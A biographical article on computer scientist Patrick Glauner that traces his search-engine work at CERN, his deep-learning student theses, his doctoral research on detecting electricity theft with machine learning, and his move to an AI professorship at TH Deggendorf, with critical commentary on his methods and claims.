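# Patrick Glauner: From CERN and Luxembourg to a Professorship of AI in Deggendorf

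## Studies in Karlsruhe and London and work at CERN, to 2015

Patrick Glauner is a German computer scientist who has been professor of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2020 at TH Deggendorf (Deggendorf Institute of Technology), a public university of applied sciences in Bavaria. He started out as a software engineer and moved into applied machine learning, spending his first working years on search engines and image classifiers. He now also advises parliaments on AI law.

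Glauner earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Karlsruhe University of Applied Sciences in 2012. He was a fellow at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2012 to 2014, and completed a master's degree in machine learning at Imperial College London in 2015. He then did a doctorate in Luxembourg. According to a speaker biography from IFF, a forum whose AI committee he coordinates, he graduated from Karlsruhe as valedictorian. German universities do not normally award that title, so it presumably means he had the best marks of his year. The same biography lists him as an alumnus of the German National Academic Foundation (Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes), which supports unusually able students with scholarships and courses, largely from public money.

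### Karlsruhe and the CERN fellowship

Germany's universities of applied sciences exist alongside its older research universities and emphasize practice. Students usually spend a semester in a company or laboratory, and professors must generally have worked outside academia for some years. In keeping with this practical focus, Glauner wrote his bachelor's thesis at CERN under the software developer Tibor Simko, while Holger Vogelsang supervised it from Karlsruhe. He dated the thesis June 2012, and CERN kept him on afterwards.

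Most fellows at CERN do applied work, although the title suggests a research physicist. Thomas-Chevreux's slides for new arrivals, *Fellows at CERN*, put 83% of fellows in applied work and 17% in research. STFC (2021), the British research funding body, describes the fellowships as two-year contracts for recent graduates, from bachelor's to doctoral level, in every department of the laboratory. CERN employs fellows and groups them with its staff, but classes students and visiting scientists separately as associates.

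Glauner's accounts of how long he stayed at CERN differ slightly. In a Deggendorf Institute of Technology press release, *AI DIT student completes internship at CERN* (2023), he speaks of "my three years at CERN" and calls them a career accelerator. But in an alumni interview with Imperial College London he gives two years, and in his thesis acknowledgements he looks forward to two more years in the team as a fellow. Some fellows did get a third year, partly funded by the European Union, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on the programme. The simpler reading is that he was counting his time there as a student. He later called for a European AI institute modelled on CERN.

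### Search in the CERN Document Server

At CERN, Glauner worked on Invenio, free software for running digital libraries, which CERN first developed in 2002 for its own repository, the CERN Document Server. *Use of Solr and Xapian in the Invenio document repository software* (Glauner, Iwaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2013) reports that by early 2013 the repository held more than 1.5 million records and 400,000 full-text documents. It had over 10,000 visits on a normal day and up to 350,000 when there was an important physics announcement. More than 30 mid-size to large repositories ran on the same software.

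In his bachelor's thesis, *Enhancing Invenio Digital Library With An External Relevance Ranking Engine*, Glauner (2012) lists the defects in how Invenio ranked search results. Invenio could rank records by how closely their wording matched the query, but it compared only metadata such as title, author and abstract, not the text of the documents. The Python code was also slow, and the developers had designed it for about a million records, while some libraries now wanted ten million.

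Word similarity has a simple geometrical basis. The program treats a record and a query as two vectors, *r* and *q*, whose entries are the weights of the terms in them, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos(\alpha) = \frac{r \cdot q}{\lVert r \rVert \, \lVert q \rVert}$$

The smaller the angle, the closer the cosine is to 1 and the higher the record ranks. In Glauner's example, two records score 0.82 and 0.83 against the same query. He simplifies the calculation for teaching by counting only the terms that the record and query share. Applied literally, this method would give a score of 1 to any record that shares just one word with the query. Invenio used a more complex weighting.

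Glauner built on an earlier project instead of trying to repair this code. That project had linked Invenio to Solr, an open-source search engine, for full-text search, and he extended the idea to ranking. He compared Solr with elasticsearch and Xapian and found no ideal candidate, so he built a generic bridge that let a library use the engine of its choice by writing an adapter. He wrote the adapters for Solr and Xapian himself.

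The Solr adapter rewrites the user's query in Solr's syntax and adds weights, so that a match in the full text can count for more or less than one in the title. Solr returns a list of records with scores. The adapter removes any record that Invenio's own search did not find, rescales the scores to run from 0 to 100, adds the records Solr did not rank, giving them a score of 0, and sorts the list. Xapian stores plain text without separate fields, so Glauner gave each field its own database, queried the databases one by one, and kept the highest score for each record.

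To test how the Solr version would scale, Glauner shuffled 400,000 records from the CERN Document Server and loaded them in eight batches of 50,000. After each batch he ran queries that ranged from the worst case, the word "of", to ordinary ones such as "higgs boson". Indexing time, index size and query time all grew roughly in line with the number of records. A preliminary run had also shown that the adapter made Solr commit its changes after every record. Moving that command to the end of the job cut the time for the step to about a quarter.

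Moving data between Solr and Invenio caused much of the remaining difficulty. A query can match hundreds of thousands of records, and passing their identifiers from Solr to Invenio took over a second. The Invenio developers worked with the team behind the Astrophysics Data System, a digital library for astronomy, to write an extension that packs the identifiers into Invenio's own binary format. With it, transferring a million identifiers took about 0.1 seconds. Ranking was approximate. If a query matched more than 10,000 records, Invenio passed on only the 10,000 most recently added to the library, though each library could change this limit. Glauner and colleagues argue that newer publications are usually more relevant, which is reasonable for someone following current experiments but less so for someone looking for a classic paper.

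When a user asked for records similar to a given one, full texts distorted the results. The team did best with title, author, abstract and keywords, although much the same metadata had seemed too limited for ranking.

The 2013 paper compares the two engines on a search for the phrase "higgs boson" in the CERN collection:

| | Solr | Xapian |
|---|---|---|
| Records found | 16,903 | 15,945 |
| Search | 0.06 s | 0.56 s |
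| Ranking, top 10 | 0.06 s | 0.40 s |
| Ranking, top 100 | 0.12 s | 0.42 s |
| Ranking, top 1,000 | 0.22 s | 0.45 s |
| Ranking, 10,000 | 1.46 s | 0.70 s |

Solr is much faster for the first page of results, which is all that most people read, but Xapian overtakes it somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 ranked records. Solr took between six and seven times as long to return 10,000 results as 1,000, so its time grew more slowly than the number of results, although Glauner and colleagues write that it becomes "exponentially slower" for larger sets. The table covers only one phrase in one collection, and the team did not test whether physicists found the new order of results more useful. The work went into use, since Invenio shipped with both adapters.

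In 2012 Glauner also co-wrote a short geometry paper, *A Simple and Correct Even-Odd Algorithm for the Point-in-Polygon Problem*. It gives a method, with proof, for deciding whether a point lies inside a polygon whose edges may cross.

### Neural networks at Imperial College London

After two years of this, he enrolled at Imperial College London because, he told the college, he wanted to learn more about AI. The class he found most rewarding was Murray Shanahan's on computational neurodynamics, in which students simulated groups of interacting neurons. His own projects used more practical artificial neural networks. In 2015 he wrote two long pieces under Maja Pantic and Stavros Petridis. Both are student work from the early years of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

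The first, *Comparison of Training Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Glauner, 2015), from April, is largely a literature review with some experiments at the end. It starts from a problem that had held the field back for decades. A neural network learns by passing its error backwards from the output and adjusting the weights of each layer on the way. In a network with many layers, this error signal can shrink to almost nothing before it reaches the first layers, which then hardly learn. One remedy was pre-training, in which each layer first learns, without labels, to model the structure of its own input. Ordinary training then adjusts the network as a whole.

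He compared three versions of the idea. A deep belief network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, which are two-layer networks that learn the probability distribution of their input. Each layer of a stacked autoencoder learns to reproduce its input from an internal code. In the denoising variant, each layer receives a corrupted input and learns to restore the clean one.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, the denoising autoencoder had the lowest error rate, at 1.94%. The deep belief network reached 2.44% and the plain autoencoder 2.54%. Glauner, a student using a ready-made toolbox, came fairly close to the best published results he cites for comparison, 1.05% and 1.2%. His procedure had weak points. He tuned each setting separately and then combined the best values, but the combination did worse than one of the changes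 alone, which had reduced the error to 1.7%. He also chose the settings by their error on the test images, which tends to make the final error rate look lower than it should.

The second experiment used photographs of faces from a 2013 contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. The task was to assign each face to one of seven emotions. The plain autoencoder had an error rate of 39.75%, against 52.977% for the winner of the contest. Kaggle had not released the labels of its test images, so Glauner divided the original training images into 3,300 for training and 800 for testing. He notes that his test set was therefore different, which means the two error rates are not directly comparable. The other two methods both had an error rate of exactly 72.25%, which also turned up under many different settings. Glauner attributes this to noise and the small number of images, but the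 exact repetition more likely means that the networks were putting every face in the same class.

By September he had abandoned pre-training, as much of the field was doing. His master's thesis, *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Smile Recognition* (Glauner, 2015), uses convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and can therefore find a feature wherever it appears. Glauner used 130,788 frames from DISFA, a collection of films of 27 people in which experts had coded the movement of the facial muscles frame by frame. For each frame, the network predicted whether the muscle movement that makes a smile was present.

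He trained some networks on the whole face and others on the mouth alone, varying the number of convolutional and ordinary layers, the number of units in each layer, and the rate of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training to keep the network from memorising its examples. A graphics processor made this feasible by running up to ten times as fast as a conventional processor. The best network, trained on the mouth alone, classified 99.45% of the test frames correctly, compared with 99.34% for the best whole-face network. Broad smiles were easier to classify than faint ones. He had also planned a second stage that would follow a smile from frame to frame, but he ran out of time to build it.

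Glauner compares his 99.45% accuracy with the 65.55%, 72.94% and 79.67% reported in the original paper on DISFA. However, 99,996 of his frames show no smile, so a program that always answered "no smile" would be right 76.5% of the time, more often than two of those three earlier methods. He also concedes that the results are "not fully comparable", because the earlier researchers trained their classifier to distinguish several intensities of smile.

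His random assignment of frames to the training, validation and test sets matters more, because neighbouring frames of a film are almost identical. Most test images therefore had a near-duplicate in the training set. The thesis shows that a network can recognise smiles on faces from its training data. Recognising them on new faces is much harder, and only a test on people absent from that data could have shown whether the network can do it. Glauner repeated one experiment ten times and the accuracy hardly changed, but he selected the frames in the same way each time.

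Glauner (2016) also published the result in a short paper, *Deep Learning For Smile Recognition*, from the University of Luxembourg, where he had begun his doctorate. The abstract compares the 99.45% with the older figures without the reservation he had made in the thesis.

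## Doctoral research on electricity theft in Luxembourg, 2015 to 2019

For his doctorate at the University of Luxembourg, Glauner worked on detecting electricity theft from power companies' customer records. He joined the university's Interdisciplinary Centre for Security, Reliability and Trust, where the computer scientist Radu State supervised him. The centre had an industrial partner, CHOICE Technologies, which sells theft detection software to utilities. According to Dahringer's *Electricity Theft Detection using Machine Learning* (2017), a bachelor's thesis from Karlsruhe that Glauner supported, CHOICE supplied data from one of its customers, a Brazilian utility, and wanted better predictions in return.

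The Luxembourg National Research Fund (FNR) funded the doctorate through a programme for research with companies, then called AFR-PPP and now Industrial Fellowships. FNR's project record, *Spatio-Temporal Processes for Electricity Theft Detection*, dates the grant from September 2016 to November 2018. Petko Valtchev of the Université du Québec à Montréal co-wrote several of the papers, and Glauner made a research visit there in 2018. He took a job at the machinery manufacturer Krones while finishing the doctorate, and defended his thesis on 18 January 2019. *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Electricity Theft and Irregular Power Usage* (Glauner, 2019) lists the full committee, which included Valtchev and Holger Vogelsang, his bachelor's supervisor from Karlsruhe.

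### From meter readings to inspections

Every grid loses some energy as heat in its wires and transformers. Non-technical losses (NTL), by contrast, are electricity that the utility delivers but does not bill correctly. Some customers tamper with the meter, run a wire around it or bribe the person who reads it. Broken meters and billing errors also cause NTL. *The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* (Glauner, Meira and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the field, cites estimates that range up to 40% of all distributed electricity in countries such as Brazil, India, Malaysia and Lebanon. The thesis puts the cost to utilities worldwide at around 100 billion US dollars a year.

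A utility could in principle measure the energy flowing into a district and subtract what the meters there record. But it would need an accurate map of the network and simultaneous readings from all the equipment, and in fast-growing grids the map soon goes out of date. Most researchers therefore look for odd patterns in individual customers' consumption.

The first step is to make the monthly readings comparable, since meter readers do not come at exactly equal intervals. For customer *m* and month *d*, the survey gives the daily average as

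$$x_d^{(m)} = \frac{L_d^{(m)}}{R_d^{(m)} - R_{d-1}^{(m)}}$$

where *L* is the consumption in kilowatt-hours since the previous reading and the denominator is the number of days between the two readings. Suppose a customer uses 300 kWh in 30 days and then 324 kWh in the next 36. The total has gone up, but the daily average has fallen from 10 to 9 kWh. Twelve or more such values in a row describe the customer's recent history.

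A classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, then compares this history with those of customers whom technicians have already inspected, and flags the suspicious ones. Technicians visit them and label each case "loss found" or "no loss found", and the next version of the classifier can learn from these labels. In the Brazilian data, one customer's consumption fell to about a fifth of its earlier level in early 2011. Technicians found the theft two years later and restored the connection, and consumption returned to its old level. A year after that, it fell to a third, and technicians visited the customer again.

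The labels are sometimes wrong. According to the survey, technicians may have taken bribes or received threats, and some thefts are too well hidden for them to see. A classifier trained on these inspections therefore learns from data in which some thieves are labeled as honest customers.

### Accuracy, AUC and the 2016 comparison

Much of the earlier research measured success by accuracy, the share of customers classified correctly. If 5% of customers steal, a program that flags nobody is 95% accurate but catches no thieves. Using only recall, the share of thieves caught, is no better, because a program that flags everybody scores 100% and technicians would have to inspect every house. Glauner had relied on accuracy himself in his smile recognition thesis. In the survey, Glauner and colleagues list one decision tree with a reported accuracy of 99.97%, and warn that such figures are not very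 informative when the classes are so unequal in size.

They recommend the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Most classifiers give each customer a score, and the utility decides how high a score must be to justify a visit. As it lowers that threshold, it catches more thieves but also bothers more honest customers. The curve plots the first rate against the second. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen thief has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest customer, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. For a classifier that only answers yes or no, the area reduces to a simple average:

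$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{recall} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

Specificity is the share of honest customers the classifier does not flag. A classifier that flags nobody has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, so their average is 0.5, the same as for random guessing.

Glauner was the first author of the paper that applied this measure to the Brazilian data. Glauner, Boechat and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Scale Detection of Non-Technical Losses in Imbalanced Data Sets*, used records of about 700,000 customers, with 31 million monthly readings and 400,000 inspection results. They compared three methods:

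- Boolean rules, from an existing CHOICE product. Experts had written 14 rules using 42 attributes, such as the change in consumption over three months, and a customer who met any one rule was a suspect.
- Fuzzy rules, which replace the sharp limits in those 14 rules with gradual ones. The team then tuned the limits automatically.
- A support vector machine, which learns from examples where to draw the boundary between two classes, leaving as wide a margin as possible.

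Because the rate of theft varies from region to region, the team drew samples with different proportions of NTL. At 5%, the AUC was 0.465 for the Boolean rules and 0.55 for each of the other two. Applied to 100,000 customers, of whom 5,000 cause losses, the published error rates work out as follows:

| | Losses found (of 5,000) | Honest customers flagged (of 95,000) | Inspections that find a loss |
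|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean rules | 2,000 | 44,650 | 4.3% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1,150 | 12,350 | 8.5% |
| Support vector machine | 3,700 | 60,800 | 5.7% |

A utility that chose addresses at random would find a loss in 5% of its inspections. The commercial rules did slightly worse than random selection, and the support vector machine did slightly better. The fuzzy rules found losses at a noticeably higher rate but missed more than three quarters of the cases. Two methods with the same AUC can therefore suit quite different utilities, and Glauner and colleagues leave the choice between them to the business.

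Even 0.55 may be slightly too high, since the team picked the best version of each tuned method by its score on test data, much as Glauner had done with handwritten digits the year before. The test may also have understated how well the Boolean rules work, because all the test cases were customers the utility had already selected for inspection. If it had selected them using similar rules, applying the Boolean rules again would have done little to distinguish between them.

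### Neighbourhoods

Consumption data alone was clearly not enough, so the group added geographic data. In *Neighborhood Features Help Detecting Non-Technical Losses in Big Data Sets*, Glauner, State and colleagues (2016) laid four grids over the utility's territory, a rectangle of roughly 200 by 500 kilometres. The grids' cells ranged from 0.625 to 40 square kilometres. For each cell they computed the proportion of customers inspected and the proportion of those inspections that found a loss. A cell with five customers, three inspections and one loss gets the values 0.6 and 0.33. This gave eight new values per customer, two from each grid. They also added some of the utility's standing data, such as customer type and connection voltage.

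On a sample with equal numbers of thieves and honest customers, the new information raised the AUC of a support vector machine from 0.521 to 0.600. It raised that of a random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees, from 0.572 to 0.618. The team then tested the best version of each of its four classifiers, all trained on balanced or nearly balanced samples, at every rate of theft from 1% to 90%. Their average AUCs were between 0.588 and 0.597, and the highest single value was 0.628.

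There is some doubt about the gain because Glauner and colleagues do not mention excluding a customer's own inspection from the figures for the cell. In a small cell where the utility had inspected only one household, the "neighbourhood" value would be the answer the classifier was supposed to predict. But if this had happened often, the scores should have been far higher than 0.6.

### Inspected customers are not a random sample

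The grid values also depend on where the utility chose to inspect, which is a problem for any method that learns from inspections. By 2017 the group had a larger data set, covering 3.6 million customers of a Brazilian utility. Technicians had inspected 620,000 of them at least once and had never inspected the other three million or so. *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?* (Glauner, Migliosi and colleagues, 2017) gives a made-up example of how the inspected customers can differ from the rest. A town in the interior has hotter summers and colder winters than a city on the coast, so its consumption varies more during the year. The utility finds this variation suspicious and inspects more customers in the town. It then trains a classifier mostly on data from the town and uses it on the city.

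Statisticians call this covariate shift. If *X* stands for what the utility knows about a customer and *Y* for whether that customer causes a loss, then

$$P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X)$$

The mix of customers in the training data differs from the mix to which the utility applies the model, but two customers with the same characteristics are equally likely to steal in either group. Collecting more data of the same kind does not correct this difference. Glauner, Valtchev and State (2018) illustrate this with the 1936 American presidential election in *Impact of Biases in Big Data*, an introductory review for researchers and practitioners. The magazine *The Literary Digest* received 2.3 million answers to its poll but predicted the wrong winner, because it had taken most of its addresses from car registrations and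 telephone directories, which mainly listed better-off people. George Gallup predicted the correct winner by polling 3,000 well-chosen people.

To measure the shift, the 2017 paper uses a neat trick. The team labelled every customer as inspected or not inspected and trained decision trees to tell the two groups apart from the utility's standing data. If inspections were random, the trees could only guess. The better they did, the more the inspected group differed from the rest. The team scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which allows for unequal groups:

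$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(d+b)(d+c)}}$$

Here *a* and *d* count the customers whom the trees correctly classified as inspected and not inspected, respectively, while *b* and *c* count those wrongly classified as inspected and not inspected. The coefficient is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect separation. Location alone gave 0.224, the class of customer (residential, industrial and so on) 0.163, and all six characteristics together 0.273. Voltage and contract status hardly mattered. Location was the only single characteristic above 0.2, a threshold that Glauner and colleagues took from a company's blog post. These values are modest. The utility had favoured certain places and types of customer, but inspected and uninspected customers still overlapped a great deal. When the team repeated the measurement within regions, municipalities and neighbourhoods, it found places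 with a much stronger shift than the state as a whole.

### More features, a hologram and a correction

Before correcting the bias, the group extracted more information from the meter readings. In *Identifying Irregular Power Usage by Turning Predictions into Holographic Spatial Visualizations*, Glauner, Dahringer and colleagues (2017) kept the 150,700 inspected customers who had an unbroken 24-month record. A third of them had caused losses. The team computed 304 features from each record, including the change from the same month a year earlier and the change from the average of the preceding months, then used statistical tests to discard 67 as irrelevant. The best classifier, again a random forest, reached an AUC of 0.660.

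The hologram was for the utility's own experts. Utilities distrusted automatic detection because it proposed too many pointless inspections, and these scores justified their distrust. An expert wearing a HoloLens, Microsoft's augmented reality headset, could walk around a three-dimensional model of a district, with green dots for regular customers and red dots for suspects. Tapping a dot showed the customer's consumption, which the expert could compare with the neighbours' before accepting or rejecting the proposed inspection. The paper claims that this would raise productivity but reports no trial comparing experts' work with and without the headset.

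The correction followed in January 2018. Glauner, State and colleagues (2018), in *On the Reduction of Biases in Big Data Sets*, gave each inspected customer a weight equal to the share of such customers in the whole population divided by their share among the inspected. If a town has 10% of all customers but 20% of the inspections, each inspected household there counts half. They computed one weight for location, one for customer class and one for class imbalance, the unequal numbers of customers with and without losses. They then combined the *n* weights of each customer *i* with a harmonic mean:

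$$\frac{1}{w_i} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{w_{i,j}}$$

This keeps a single extreme value from dominating. Weights of 1, 1 and 10 have an ordinary average of 4 but a harmonic mean of about 1.4. The method is simpler than the one Glauner had proposed to the FNR, which relied on spatial point processes and Hawkes processes. Spatial point processes model how events scatter over an area. In Hawkes processes, one event makes another more likely for a while, as when a thief's neighbours learn how to steal electricity too. His papers discuss both but report no results with either.

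With each correction the random forest did better on the same 150,700 customers:

| Biases corrected | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.595 |
| Class imbalance | 0.644 |
| Class imbalance and location | 0.714 |
| Class imbalance, location and customer class | 0.740 |

The fair baseline is the second row, or the 0.660 of the hologram paper, which had already allowed for class imbalance. Compared with that, correcting covariate shift raised the score by 0.08 to 0.10, about as much as the neighbourhood and customer data had at their best. The gain is slightly puzzling because the team tested its models on inspected customers held back from the same biased group. Weights that make the training data resemble the whole population make it less like those test customers, so one would expect the score to stay level or drop. Glauner and colleagues do not say whether they also weighted the test cases.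 They name a hand-picked, unbiased test set as future work, and only such a test could show how well the corrected model works on the three million customers whom nobody had inspected.

### "Breakthrough results"

When Glauner became a professor, the FNR, which had funded his doctorate, celebrated with an article titled *Industrial Fellowship alumni secures Full Professorship at age 30*. The article credits his thesis with "breakthrough results on real-world big data sets of millions of customers". The thesis abstract has almost the same sentence, with "appreciable" in place of "breakthrough".

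An AUC of 0.740 means that the model ranks a customer with a loss above one without in about three cases out of four. This is a clear improvement on 0.55, although the two figures come from different samples. It is useful to a company that pays for every visit, but still far from reliable detection. The 2016 paper describes its models as about to go into a CHOICE product, and in 2019 Glauner writes that the systems "are being deployed". None of the papers reports how many more losses technicians found as a result, which is the figure a utility would ask for first. The group's more lasting contribution is probably its attention to measurement. It insisted on AUC in a field that was reporting accuracies of 99%, and asked who had been left out of the data.

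Researchers have since moved to smart meters and deep learning. In *Towards Intelligent Energy Security*, Olowookere, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) combine readings at 15-minute intervals with neural networks that follow the layout of the grid. They report an AUC of 0.894 for their best conventional classifier, but they took their labels from fixed rules rather than inspections, so the score largely shows how well the classifier reproduces those rules. Real labels remain scarce. A Greek data set in *Towards automated data analysis* (2026) covers 1.23 million accounts and includes 3,842 confirmed cases of NTL, but no customer whom an inspector has confirmed as honest.

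## From industry to a professorship in Deggendorf, 2018 to 2026

Glauner went into industry in 2018 and held two management jobs there before returning to higher education as a professor about two years later. In 2018 he also took an MBA from the Quantic School of Business and Technology, which teaches online.

### Krones and Alexander Thamm

Krones, a Bavarian company, builds machines that fill, label and pack bottles and cans. Glauner joined it as innovation manager for AI. He told FNR that he was responsible for the corporate AI strategy and for putting it into practice in the company's operations and products. He thinks his doctorate helped him find work in industry, because the fund had paid for him to attend many conferences, where he gave talks and tutorials. He later taught a course and edited a book on deciding where a company should use AI.

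In 2019 he moved to Alexander Thamm, a data and AI consultancy in Munich, to head its Data Academy. Deggendorf Institute of Technology's *DigiHealthDay Speaker*, a biography from about 2021, lists the post but doesn't describe it. A consultancy's academy normally trains its clients' employees, so the job probably brought him closer to teaching.

### A full professor at 30

Glauner became professor of AI at TH Deggendorf in February 2020, aged 30. He had never been a postdoc, the temporary research job that people who want an academic career usually take after a doctorate. This was possible because Bavarian law sets different conditions for appointing professors at the state's two main types of university.

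Hochschule München's *Einstellungsvoraussetzungen für ProfessorInnen* (2019) reprints the law as it stood nine months before his appointment. Professors of academic subjects at both types need a degree, an aptitude for teaching and a special ability for research, which they normally prove with a good doctorate. A research university also requires further scholarly achievements. Candidates can show these with a habilitation (a second qualification after the doctorate), a junior professorship or work of equal weight. A university of applied sciences asks for professional experience instead:

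- The candidate must have worked for at least five years since graduating, with special achievements in applying or developing scientific knowledge.
- At least three of those years must have been outside higher education.
- Time as a research assistant counts for two years at most.
- In special cases, a candidate can replace the years outside with at least five years of work in which a university and an outside employer cooperated.

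The law also allows exceptions, including for outstanding practitioners whom a university has a special interest in hiring. Bavaria has since replaced that law, but the new provision, Gesetze Bayern's *Art. 57 Einstellungsvoraussetzungen für Professorinnen und Professoren*, keeps these conditions almost word for word.

Glauner's two industry jobs lasted about two years in total, less than the three years outside higher education that the law requires. His two years as a CERN fellow probably made up the difference, since CERN is not a university. Counting them, he passed three years in 2019, and two years from his doctorate would bring his total experience to just over five. On this reading, he became eligible only shortly before he started at TH Deggendorf. The university may have counted differently or made an exception.

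By his own account, Germany has very few positions between postdoc and full professor, but "there are opportunities for managers in industry to directly become full professors". He told FNR that he was glad to have switched to a full-time management role when he did. His account is accurate for universities of applied sciences, where moving in from industry is the normal route. Those in Bavaria even ran a recruitment campaign, reported by the news service idw, on the theme that practice counts. At a research university, Glauner would have needed more scholarly work after his doctorate. Readers outside Germany can miss this difference because his biographies translate the title as "Full Professor". His age is still unusual, since someone who graduates at 22 or 23 and takes a doctorate can hardly meet the conditions much before 30.

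### Competing with online courses

In *Staying Ahead in the MOOC-Era by Teaching Innovative AI Courses* (Glauner, 2021), he asks why anyone should still spend three to five years on a degree. Massive open online courses (MOOCs) had spread since about 2011, when Stanford professors including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun put their AI courses online. Anyone could now learn from well-known professors at little or no cost.

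Glauner expects this to hurt universities. Within a few years, many very good school leavers might skip a degree, learn the practical skills online in a year or less, and "outperform traditional university graduates on the jobs market". With fewer young people in rich countries, politicians might close departments or whole universities. Degree programmes outside computer science that kept ignoring AI would "almost certainly train their students for unemployment".

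He supports the first prediction with examples of people who found well-paid jobs soon after an online course, citing a newspaper article and LinkedIn. These examples show that this is possible, but not how common it is, and he gives no figures on school leavers who chose online courses over a degree.

His solution is for universities to offer what online courses cannot, especially equipment and larger projects. He describes two courses he started in 2020. The first is on computer vision, the analysis of images by computer. He reviewed courses at Stanford, MIT and Imperial College London, among others, and chose the topics he considered most useful for real problems. The first half of the term covers topics from cameras and edge detection to neural networks and the basics of mobile robots. He teaches older methods alongside neural networks because successful applications tend to combine them,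 particularly when there are few training images.

In the second half, students do their own project, alone or in small groups. Glauner encourages them to use the Jetbot, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a graphics processor, so that they see how their programs behave in the real world. During the pandemic, they could take the robots home.

Nineteen students signed up for the first course and completed ten projects. About half of the projects used the robot, for example to follow an object or to map its surroundings while tracking its own position. The others included a face mask detector and a program that adds up the coins in a photograph, even in mixed currencies. Glauner singles out the coin program, whose makers had to collect their own pictures of coins from different angles and with different reflections. This was good practice, but someone taking an online course could have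 done the same at home with a camera and an ordinary computer, so the hardware was an advantage for only about half of the projects.

The course scored 1.3 in the university's formal evaluation, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Glauner does not report how many of the 19 students answered. Some students wanted a longer introduction to the software for building neural networks so they could start their projects faster, and he added one the following year.

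### Managing AI projects

The second course, Innovation Management for AI, lasts four days. On the first day, Glauner covers regulation, ethics, the history of AI and its periods of disappointment, and how a company should organise its data and staff. Students then spend two days working out how a company of their choice could introduce AI, and present their plans on the last day. He had found introductions to AI for managers, but nothing on business for AI specialists.

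He justifies the course with the claim that some 80% of AI projects fail or bring no financial value. The figure comes from a 2019 white paper by Nimdzi Insights, a market research firm for the translation industry, and is weak evidence about AI projects in general. He used it again around 2023 in an interview with Huawei, *Not a silver bullet*, where he blamed executives who start projects without a business goal. That explanation is plausible, but his doctoral work suggests another cause, since the Brazilian utility had a clear goal and the first models still performed barely better than chance.

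The first course had 21 participants, who produced 11 case studies. Most were part-time computer science students who could bring problems from their own jobs. A few business students contributed what the computer scientists lacked. Glauner reports very positive feedback but no score, because the university did not evaluate intensive courses.

When he offered the two courses again, sign-ups more than doubled, which he takes as a sign that students liked them. A simpler explanation is that the number of students far enough along to take such courses was probably rising anyway, because TH Deggendorf had only started its AI bachelor's degree in October 2019. He also did not compare his students with people who had learned the same subjects online, although his argument depends on that comparison.

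### The English-language degree and other work at Deggendorf

In March 2021 TH Deggendorf announced an English-language version of the AI degree, to start that October, with Glauner as its future coordinator. According to its press release, *Neuer Studiengang Artificial Intelligence soll Studierende aus ganz Europa an die TH* (2021), this was the first technical bachelor's degree in Deggendorf taught in English. The planned curriculum had more than ten modules on AI and eleven on core computer science. Students would spend the fifth semester working in a company, and those from abroad would also learn German.

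Students could take the first two semesters either in Deggendorf or entirely online. The online option is somewhat at odds with Glauner's paper from the same year, which presents being on site as a university's main advantage over online courses. But it made sense for a university in rural Bavaria that wanted students from all over Europe, especially during a pandemic.

Glauner also edited books published by Springer. *Innovative Technologies for Market Leadership* appeared in 2020, and *Creating Innovation Spaces* and *Digitalization in Healthcare* in 2021. The first includes his chapter on how companies can use AI, which he drew on for the innovation management course. He edited the healthcare volume with Philipp Plugmann and Guido Lerzynski. According to Akademibokhandeln's page for the volume, its chapters are by specialists in fields from AI and hospital management to radiology and dentistry.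 The books are mainly for people who run companies or hospitals.

In February 2022 the university announced that *CDO Magazine*, a publication for chief data officers, had put him on its annual list of leading academics in data. Deggendorf Institute of Technology's press release *Selected by CDO Magazine* (2022) calls him "one of the world's leading data scientists" and names two professors from TU Munich as the other Germans on the list. It gives only their "intensive commitment in 2021" as the reason for choosing the three. By 2024 his biographies said the magazine had "ranked" him among the world's academic data leaders, which sounds slightly grander than being on a list. The listing is a sign of his visibility in the profession more than a judgement on his research.

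He also kept up his connection with CERN. Deggendorf Institute of Technology reported that one of its AI students began a year's internship there in September 2022 and that Glauner visited him at the laboratory. From 11 to 14 March 2024, the university hosted the CERN Spring Campus, a series of computer science lectures that CERN holds in a different member state each year. The university also announced a hackathon, a short programming competition, in its press release *CERN Spring Campus on Computer Science* (2023). Glauner presented the event in the release, which contains no explanation of how it came to Deggendorf.

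### skyrocket.ai

Alongside the professorship, Glauner runs skyrocket.ai, an AI consulting firm that he had founded by about 2021. According to its own description, reproduced on a business data site as Crustdata's *About skyrocket.ai GmbH*, the firm advises executives and other consulting firms, and offers workshops and coaching. It promises to help German and European companies "remain world market leaders". In November 2024 he spoke about using AI in business at a conference in Düsseldorf. The programme, T3CON24's *Prof. Dr. Patrick Glauner*, listed him under the company's name, not the university's.

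The consultancy and the innovation management course deal with much the same problem. This can help the teaching, because a professor who advises companies has recent cases to discuss. The consultancy also gives him a commercial interest in the message that companies must adopt AI and usually get it wrong without expert help. The message may still be true, but that interest is a reason to want better evidence than the 80% figure.

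Glauner's entry in the register of people who lobby the German parliament and government dates from March 2022 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). He registered as an individual, under the category for science and higher education, and describes his activity as consulting on AI and digitalisation. The entry does not name skyrocket.ai. He declares that he acts only in his own interest, has no lobbying clients and spent nothing on lobbying in 2025. He lists one membership, in the KI Bundesverband, an association of German AI companies.

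### AI and engineers' jobs

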